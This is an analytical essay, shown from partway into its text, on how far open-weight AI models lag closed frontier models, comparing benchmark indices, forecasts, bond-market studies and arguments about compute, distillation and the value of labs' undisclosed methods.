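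In version 5, tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60 per cent of the index. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the wider gap might mean that open models had benefited more than closed ones from public tests. But the new version also covers different skills. In Moonshot's own results, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific research tasks, and by 21.5 points on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions. The two tests make up 15 and 10 per cent of the index. If the index is a weighted average of percentage scores, they account for about 6 of the 12 points. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which the two models were almost level.

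### A quarter of the days in 2027

FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, gives a 13 per cent probability that an open-weight model will be the single top-ranked model on a major composite leaderboard for at least 25 per cent of the days in 2027. The question has not yet been resolved.

FutureSearch gives an open-weight model a 35 to 45 per cent chance of reaching first place at some point in the year, most plausibly during a lull in closed releases. That model, or a succession of open models, would then have to hold the lead for a total of 91 days, with a tied day counting as half. FutureSearch's final forecast is 13 per cent, which implies a 29 to 37 per cent chance that open models would lead for long enough if one reached first place.

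That second step looks reasonable. FutureSearch cites a finding that the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks. If leads ended at a constant rate, the share lasting at least 13 weeks (91 days) would be 0.5^(13/7), or about 28 per cent. Several shorter leads could also add up to 91 days. But a lead won during a lull would probably end sooner than most, because the closed companies would have new models on the way.

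The first step is much harder to check because it concerns something that has never happened. FutureSearch started from a 9-point gap on the Intelligence Index, where the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Kimi K3 scored 57 in mid-July, apparently within days of the forecast, which cut the gap to 3 points. The October rebuild then widened it to 12. A forecast about a leaderboard in 2027 therefore depends partly on which tests its owners choose.

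The answer also depends on which leaderboard is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on the old version of the Intelligence Index, but it ranked 29th in IT之家's November summary of the Arena text leaderboard, seven places below Kimi K3. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 39 rating points ahead of Kimi K3. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi K3's about 56 per cent of the time. An open model could therefore rank 22nd and still be close to the leader in the quality that users notice.

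Secret techniques play little part in FutureSearch's reasoning. It expects closed companies to keep the lead because they have more compute and can respond quickly, and it doubts that Western companies will release their best models openly. Meta, for example, kept its Muse Spark models closed. Even companies that release their weights may deliberately make the open version weaker, which creates a gap unrelated to what they know. According to kv.by, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it thinks open models shouldn't make attacks easier. The original solved 90.5 per cent of the problems in an internal hacking test, and the open version solved 81 per cent.

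Traders on Manifold have also bet on Carlini's question about the delay between closed and open models. In May 2026, the market for 2027 showed an expected delay of 9.3 months and an 18 per cent chance of no delay. In April, the market for 2030 showed an expected delay of 21.6 months and a 15 per cent chance of no delay. These prices suggest a widening gap, the opposite of Dborin's line. But the first market had two traders and the second had five, so the prices may reflect little more than one person's opinion.

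### What bond prices suggest

Financial markets can also show what people expect, without a survey. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how interest rates moved around the releases of open and closed models.

The theory is that people save less if they expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, because in either case money saved for later is worth less to them. Lenders then demand higher long-term interest rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that yields on long-term American government bonds tended to fall around major releases, nearly all of closed models. Björkegren added more open-weight models, which gave him 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025.

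He studied the period from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Many of these periods overlap, so he estimated all the effects together:

daily change in yield = trend + open-release effect + closed-release effect + remainder

Each release effect has a separate value for every day of the period. If a date falls ten days after an open release and three days before a closed one, the equation includes both effects. Adding up the daily values gives the total movement relative to the trend.

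By the end of the period, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and risen by 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference of 27 to 30 basis points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The net effect across all releases was close to zero. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which are closer to the real interest rate in the theory, showed the same pattern at a little over half the size.

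The difference held up in most of Björkegren's checks, including leaving out releases, changing the length of the period and comparing the results with 5,000 random draws of dates. The evidence for the rise around open releases alone was weaker, and in some tests he couldn't distinguish it from the ordinary trend. Dividing the releases by whether the weights were open explained the movements better than dividing them by the model's score, its distance from the frontier or the direction in which forecasts of human-level AI moved.

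The size of the effect is a reason for caution. If each of the 24 closed releases had permanently lowered yields by 15 basis points, together they would have lowered them by 3.6 percentage points. Long-term yields averaged only about 4.25 per cent in 2023 and 2024. Björkegren acknowledges that release dates may coincide with other news that moves the bond market.

Even if the releases did move yields, the movements don't measure the value of secret techniques. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead many more firms to borrow for their own AI projects, which would raise interest rates. Investors might also expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to be more dangerous. All of these explanations would work equally well if the closed companies had no secrets.

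If investors treated an open release as news about the value of secrets, they would probably react more strongly when the open model was close to the frontier. Björkegren found no consistent difference by distance from the frontier, but the comparison mixed open and closed releases, whose opposite effects could cancel out.

Share prices should be more informative, because a company whose secrets lose their value should be worth less. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. The estimates are imprecise, though, and when the 2025 releases are included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrets are most in question, had no publicly traded shares in those years. Nvidia's fall came a full week after R1's release, and because Nvidia sells chips,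 its share price depends on how much computing investors expect AI companies to buy.

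## How do judged gaps compare with measured ones?

Forecasts that name a length of time are the easiest to check, because researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to reach closed models' scores. Different methods give lags of about two to ten months, so a judgment of six months can look too high or too low depending on the measurement used.

### Three lags for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. Raschka puts it only 71 days behind closed models. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high or higher to when the open model's weights came out. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

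By a third measure, Llama was on par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Llama scored 128, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model before o1-mini, scored 130. Epoch AI treats the two as equal because the difference is not statistically significant.

These answers are compatible because the best closed models improved little in the year after GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 126, and GPT-4o scored 128 14 months later. Llama came more than a year after GPT-4 but only ten weeks after GPT-4o. A prediction in March 2023 that open developers would need more than a year to match GPT-4 and an estimate in July 2024 that they were about two months behind were therefore both right.

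The choice of lag changes the estimated value of secret methods. If compute is equal and methods improve threefold a year, a 16-month lag corresponds to a compute multiplier of 4.3, and a 71-day lag corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2. The larger multiplier describes how far methods advanced while no open model matched GPT-4. The smaller one is closer to the leaders' advantage on the day Llama came out, by which time Meta had passed GPT-4.

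Even the 16-month figure depends on how near-ties are counted. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. By that rule, an open model had matched GPT-4 about two months before Metaculus resolved its question.

### How Epoch AI gets four months, or six

Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, open models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, which it describes as around three, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It tracked the best closed and best open scores over time, measured how much later open models got to each score that both had reached, and averaged those delays.

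Using a different procedure, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it drew many random samples of its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score for each sample. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so it can count as level with a closed model that beats it in 94 per cent of them. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's own score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

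On the last day of the period, Kimi K2.6 led the open models with a score of 151.6. Closed models had passed that level 191 days (just over six months) earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, close to the period's average gap of 8 points. Epoch AI likens 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Someone could use the same scores to defend a lag of four months, six months or more than eight.

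The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind. The two averages are weighted differently, the earlier equally by score and the later equally by day, and four months is well within the earlier interval.

In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because it hadn't yet scored newer open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which it thought were likely to improve on DeepSeek's updated R1. The May 2026 scores don't show that improvement. gpt-oss-120b has 140.8 and the updated R1 has 142.2, a difference small enough to be noise.

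### Raschka's series to December 2026

Raschka used the Progress Index to compare models over several years because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. Artificial Analysis calculates the Progress Index with item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This puts models that were given different tests on one scale.

He found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The gap narrowed across those three releases, but Amazon's Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model when its weights came out on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had slipped to 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. It scored 337 on that date, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September,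 while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

A lag measured on release day is usually shorter than the average over all days, because the lag grows until a better open model appears. Kimi K3's weights were due by 27 July, 100 days before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no better open model had appeared in between, the lag would have climbed from 95 days to 195 and then dropped to 64. The average over those 100 days would have been about 145 days, or nearly five months, even though neither model was much more than three months behind at release. This difference in measurement may explain some of the disagreement between Raschka's recent figures and Epoch AI's averages.

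The measured lag also depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a 2026 post, plots the lag of each leading open model on the ECI. The post reports that the result differed meaningfully from a similar chart based on Artificial Analysis' index, in which the lag seemed to collapse at the end. Dborin's falling line also came from an Artificial Analysis index.

### Private tests and hacking

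All of these figures rely heavily on public tests. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. The estimate also leaves out closed companies' unreleased models.

A comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 suggests that the effect is large. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The comparison measured how long after a closed model an open one first reached each of a series of scores, usually spaced five percentage points apart. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. If methods improve threefold a year, a nine-month lag would be worth a multiplier of 2.3, compared with 1.4 for a four-month lag.

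The private figure could be too high. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Some closed developers have also had access to material from tests that count as private, which could make their models cross the marks too early. Few benchmarks cover all the important models, so someone has to judge which crossings to accept. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgments, and the human researchers overruled it in several cases.

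The UK government's AI Security Institute separately measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

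AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. It regards the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model can stall either when it can't hack the next machine or when it loses track of a long plan. Its testers also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

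A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, after the release of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched but before the release of GLM-5.2 itself, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and the measured lag will grow until one does.

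Kimi K3, which was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, didn't close that gap either. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the most recent closed models in early tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of dated summaries, puts the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model on its cyber index. It also reports a lag of about 7 months on reasoning about photos of partly built IKEA furniture, a test that few developers probably had in mind during training.

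### What each judge was asked

Few of the judgments in earlier sections can be set against any of these numbers, because most of the judges were estimating something else.

| Judge | What they estimated | Judged | Measured | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's question, 2024 | Usual delay before an open model matches the best closed one | About 24 months | 16 months for GPT-4, 130 days for o1-preview | Yes, too long |
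| Amodei, January 2025 | Age of the American models that DeepSeek-V3 came close to | 7–10 months | 3.5 months on the ECI | Yes, too long |
| Metaculus, closing forecast | Whether an open model would match the original GPT-4 before 2025 | 99% | It did, in July 2024 | Yes, but the forecast came late |
| Dborin, 2026 | Date when the lag reaches zero | 3 December 2026 | Closed models still ahead | Yes, too early |
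| Manifold traders, May 2026 | Delay behind the best closed model of 2027 | 9.3 months | None yet | Not yet |
| Dean, April 2025 | China's lag behind American companies' *internal* models until early 2027 | About 6 months | None | No |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Months of advance knowledge worth as much as a job at an AI company | 2.5 months | None | No |

The measured value for Amodei's estimate is calculated from Epoch AI's October 2025 scores. DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and scored 132.3. The first closed model to pass that level was o1-mini, released 105 days earlier. Seven to ten months before V3, the range Amodei named, the best closed models were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. They scored about 127 and 128, so V3 was clearly better on this index. He may have been dating American models from when they were trained rather than released, or giving weight to internal tests in which V3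 did worse.

Carlini's figure of 24 months is about right for GPT-4 if the count starts at the end of pre-training. No similar starting point makes it fit o1, since even counting from the first Q* reports gives only 14 months.

Dean's six months and Raschka's 93 days would agree if American companies had reached the same score internally about three months before releasing a model that could reach it. Raschka notes that something like this may have happened, but outsiders can't confirm it. Shlegeris's 2.5 months is very close to Llama's 71 days only by coincidence.

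Aschenbrenner's prediction of "far more divergence" between open and closed models isn't in the table because he gave no size or date. Release-day lags on Raschka's index provide little support for it so far, since they were 71 days in July 2024, a month after he published, and 64 in November 2026. The growing lag on private tests fits his prediction better.

Only four judgments can be scored, which is too few for a useful average error. Two people overestimated the delay, one expected it to vanish sooner than it did, and the Metaculus forecast was right.

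### How well experts predict benchmark scores

Expert panels have a longer record on the related question of how fast the best AI systems will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts.

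Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, show the probability each group gave to the results language models reached on three benchmarks, and to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, when one did.

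| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so these failures are not independent. The forecasters were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so a general distrust of new technology does not explain the failures. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

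The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made the same kind of mistake. In November and December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

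That result rests on very few problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent for 2026 corresponds to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The benchmark's organisers regularly replace the problems, and later models may score lower on a new set, though the institute says its question will resolve at 33 per cent or more.

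### Does the same error affect forecasts of a gap?

Underestimating AI progress makes some forecasts about open models wrong but does not affect others. Suppose the best open model is 8 points behind the best closed one, and both improve by 12 points a year. The open developers will reach today's best closed score in eight months. Because that score is a fixed target, a forecaster who expects half as much progress, 6 points a year, will predict twice as long, sixteen months.

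The gap a year from now is another matter. If she underestimates both sides by 6 points, she still predicts a gap of 8 and is exactly right. If she underestimates the closed models by 6 points and the open ones by only 2, she predicts a gap of 4, which is too small. Reverse those two errors and she predicts 12. More generally, if her forecasts of the two scores have errors with the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation of ρ, then

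standard deviation of the error in the gap = s × √(2(1 − ρ))

If *s* is 6 points and the two scores' errors are uncorrelated, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, more than for either score. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 2.7. Any correlation above 0.5 makes the gap easier to forecast than either score. The correlation is probably high, since news of a general speed-up affects both sides, but nobody seems to have published an estimate. The institute could calculate one from its panel's question about open and closed models, because each panelist forecast both scores.

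The tournament and LiveCodeBench results can't show how judged gaps compare with measured ones. They cover forecasts of the best score by any AI system, usually a closed model, and there is no similar record of forecasts for the best open model. If experts have underestimated closed models more than open ones, they should also have underestimated the gap between them.

The forecasts in earlier sections fit this account loosely. People usually overestimated how long it would take to reach a fixed target. For moving targets, they erred in both directions. Metaculus forecasters were too doubtful about open models at the start of 2025, while Dborin's line was too optimistic about the end of 2026.

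In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of its questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The average lag has also moved slowly. Someone who predicted in October 2025 that Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 months would still hold in early 2026 would have been wrong by about two weeks, although Epoch AI's change of method makes that error look slightly smaller or larger than it was.

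## Does catching up show that the secrets were worth little?

The short lag between open and closed models is the main reason Buck Shlegeris gives for doubting that the leading companies have much "secret sauce". The argument runs as follows:

1. An open-weight model reaches a closed model's score after a few months.
2. Its developer's methods are therefore at most a few months behind.
3. A few months of progress in methods is worth only a small compute multiplier.
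4. So the closed developer's undisclosed techniques are worth little.

Anyone can check the scores, but equal scores don't show that two developers' methods are equally good, because a developer can match a score by using more chips, copying a rival's outputs or preparing for the test. Even if the methods are equally good, the follower may have learned them through a leak, and a leaked technique can be extremely valuable to whoever has it.

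### A four-month lag with equal methods

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold over four months (15^(4/12)). At any given date, the best closed model therefore has about 2.5 times the effective compute of a model four months behind it.

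Methods account for a factor of 1.4 in that gap, and the leader's extra chips account for the other 1.7. But this split assumes that the follower has exactly as much compute as the leader had four months ago. If the follower's actual compute is known, the leader's advantage in methods is

advantage in methods = 15^(L/12) ÷ (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A closed developer with 2.5 times the follower's compute could be four months ahead without better methods. With a larger compute advantage, it could have the same lead even with worse methods. The table also shows a nine-month lag, because *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests.

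| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Advantage in methods, four-month lag | Advantage in methods, nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The threefold rate may be too low for a follower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a four-month lag would be a 4.3- to 6.7-fold gap in effective compute. But rates that high probably include some distillation, because the most efficient small models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones.

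The actual compute gap seems large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also cites estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. For a tenfold gap and a four-month lag, the table implies that the open developers' methods are four times better than the leaders'.

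That is hard to believe, so something other than methods and chips must be shortening the lag.

### Can a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Epoch AI's essay discusses whether a "compute-poor" laboratory could make up a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one.

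A shortage of chips does push developers to be inventive. DeepSeek developed GRPO, the learning algorithm behind R1, and a more efficient form of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. But developers need compute to run the experiments that show which ideas work at scale. Most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The richer laboratories also pay junior researchers about twice as much. The essay concludes that richer laboratories are, if anything, more likely to find new methods, and notes that scaling laws and reasoning models both came from rich companies.

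The value of compute is hard to separate from the value of secrets, because a laboratory with ten times the chips can test many more ideas and keep the results to itself. Some of the advantage that an outsider attributes to the laboratory's chips may come from techniques that those chips helped it discover.

Copying can work quickly even when little is public. The essay's example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academic researchers built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, because DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. The outline was therefore enough to recover most of the performance. The ten-point gap may be due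 partly to the missing details and partly to the smaller training run.

The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that's true, a rich competitor could work out the method in far less than the 130 days that passed before R1 appeared.

The essay supposes that a new training run takes three months, so a follower that learned every method on the day of a closed release would still finish three months later. Production time alone could then account for most of a four-month lag. A follower that can update an existing model, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on V3, would need less time.

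The leaders also copy from others. They read the papers that open developers publish, and researchers move between richer and poorer laboratories in both directions. The essay cites an economic estimate that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. The estimate isn't directly comparable, but it doesn't suggest that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

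### How distillation hides a gap in methods

Training on the leaders' outputs is the most promising of these strategies because it mainly benefits whoever is behind. It also makes the lag weak evidence about methods.

Suppose a closed developer has 10 units of compute and methods three times as efficient as an open developer's, which gives it 30 units of effective compute. The open developer has 4 units of compute, but distilling the closed developer's outputs triples its effective compute to 12. The gap is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, or four months at the rates above. An observer who knows that the closed developer has 2.5 times the compute will conclude that the two have equally good methods, even though the closed developer's are three times as efficient. If the closed developer cut off access to its outputs, the gap would grow to 7.5, or about nine months.

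It is uncertain how much distillation really helps. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Gains in larger models vary more. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, it saved several-fold in pre-training compute on difficult science questions and several orders of magnitude on competition mathematics. A developer who cares about general ability can't expect savings as large as those in mathematics. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution in that case.

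Distillation requires little text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. According to the essay, MiniMax's alleged 10 million or more exchanges could have yielded about 100 billion tokens.

A follower can gain only so much from distillation. Small models retain less of the teacher's ability, and they may do well on a few benchmarks without being good in general. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually requires reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs its own practice environments and training systems. Epoch AI's essay includes a guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

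That guess allows a rough test of Shlegeris's view. With a tenfold compute gap and a four-month lag, the leaders' methods look only a quarter as good as the followers'. If distillation is worth a factor of 3 to 6, correcting for it puts the leaders' advantage at a factor of 0.75 to 1.5, which fits his belief that there isn't much secret sauce. Using the nine-month lag on private tests raises the advantage to a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which fits less well. Both ranges are below the factor of 10 to 100 that Aschenbrenner thought American companies' secrets could be worth.

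But this result depends on the size of the compute gap. The comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu AI includes spending on experiments and on serving customers, and the gap between individual training runs may be smaller. If that gap is fivefold rather than tenfold, the leaders' advantage doubles in every case, to between 1.5 and about 9.

### Which way each explanation pushes the estimate

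Someone who attributes the whole lag to secret methods will make the following errors.

| What else is going on | Effect on the measured lag | Secret methods look |
|---|---|---|
| The closed developer has more compute | Longer | Too valuable |
| The follower needs time to train a model | Longer | Too valuable |
| The follower distils from closed models | Shorter | Not valuable enough |
| The follower tunes its model to public tests | Shorter | Not valuable enough |
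| Closed developers hold models back before release | Shorter | Not valuable enough |
| Methods leak, or staff take them to new employers | Shorter | Not valuable enough |
| Other laboratories discover the method themselves | Shorter | Depends on what "value" means |

Tuning to public tests makes the lag look shorter only if followers do more of it than leaders. The longer lag on private tests suggests that they do. At the rates used above, a nine-month lag implies a gap in effective compute three times as large as a four-month lag does.

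Delays before release have a similar effect. If a closed company finishes a model three months before selling it, and open developers release theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of seven. The gap in effective compute is then a factor of 4.9 rather than 2.5. Outsiders can rarely see such delays, so they can't reliably correct for them.

A technique that leaks may still have been valuable, because a leak shows only that the company failed to protect it. If a security team saw a four-month lag and relaxed its precautions, more techniques could leak and the next lag could be even shorter. Shlegeris has heard apparent leaks himself, so leaks may well be part of the reason open models are close behind.

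Independent discovery is different because security can't prevent it. A technique such as the Chinchilla scaling laws can have a large compute multiplier but give none of the laboratories that found it an advantage over the others. An expert who says a laboratory's secrets are worth "not much" could mean either that the techniques do little or that everyone else will soon have them.

### How much of frontier performance does compute explain?

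Mertens and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing models' scores with their training compute instead of measuring a lag. They conclude from a regression on 809 models that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. The share is 77 per cent for the early Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. They infer that no company is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

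This supports the view that secrets matter little at the frontier, but it mostly describes progress over time. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between those two models, so almost any difference in methods looks small by comparison. The value of a secret depends on how two rivals compare at the same date, when the compute gap might be tenfold. In the study's equation, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. OpenAI's company effect is 0.52 higher than DeepSeek's, so the difference in efficiency between them would count for about two thirds as much as a tenfold compute gap. The estimate for OpenAI is too imprecise to rely on that comparison, but it shows that compute can account for 80 to 90 per cent of progress over two years without accounting for the same share of a company's lead.

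Away from the frontier, companies' own methods matter much more. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro. The compute needed fell 50-fold from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and company effects and shared progress contributed about equally to the reduction. This contrast with the frontier is partly a result of how the comparison is set up, because when the score stays fixed and the model shrinks, better methods have to make up for the missing compute.

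Small models are also cheaper to experiment on, and they can be trained to imitate larger "teacher" models. The study counts the use of teacher models as part of a developer's secret sauce. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The study puts Minitron's compute at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a model of that size on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure apparently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Part of the 50-fold saving therefore comes from Nvidia's earlier training of that model.

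The study also found that efficiency varies widely within companies. After allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as its models at the 10th, even though the people who built them had access to many of the same secrets. An open model that matches a closed one may therefore be an unusually good model from an average laboratory, so the match is weak evidence about the two companies' methods in general.

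#### Problems with the compute figures

The frontier result depends heavily on compute figures that are partly guesses. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷). According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth as much. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, gives GPT-4.5 ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. On the usual estimate for GPT-4, that would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

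If GPT-4.5's compute is reduced to Grok 4's level, compute contributes 2.2 log-odds of the total rise of 2.5, down from 2.9. With the lower figure, it contributes about 1.9. Compute is still the largest factor in both cases, but GPT-4.5 looks less inefficient because the model's own effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.6 or −0.3, respectively.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without these outside estimates. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best model, and they report that compute still dominates, contributing 1.5. (The published total doesn't match its components, but the two models' scores imply a rise of about 1.8.) This check also has a serious problem, because it puts V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. The study's formula gives the higher figure if it counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses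 only 37 billion of them for each token.

With Epoch AI's figure and the study's other coefficients unchanged, compute contributes about 0.55 of the 1.8, or 30 per cent, and better methods contribute the rest. Compute therefore explains most of the frontier result when GPT-4.5 is the best model, but not when V3 is.

Whitfill (2025) raises a further problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. His argument concerns the estimates by Ho and colleagues, but it also applies here. If developers use their best methods on their biggest runs, a regression without data on those methods will attribute their benefits to compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute comes with methods that are twice as efficient. Effective compute then rises 20-fold, and compute accounts for only about three quarters of the improvement that the regression attributes to it.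 Company effects don't remove this bias, because they capture a developer's average efficiency and not the extra care it takes with its flagship models.

### When less compute won

The study's data end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added those models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest factor.

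Later models are stronger evidence that methods matter. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, while probably using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which it estimates can cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold, though the figure varies with the benchmark. In its example, $2 million of the new post-training and $20 million of pre-training match a model that would otherwise need $200 million of pre-training. The saving applies only to the final training run, and developers had to spend more on experiments to make the new methods work.

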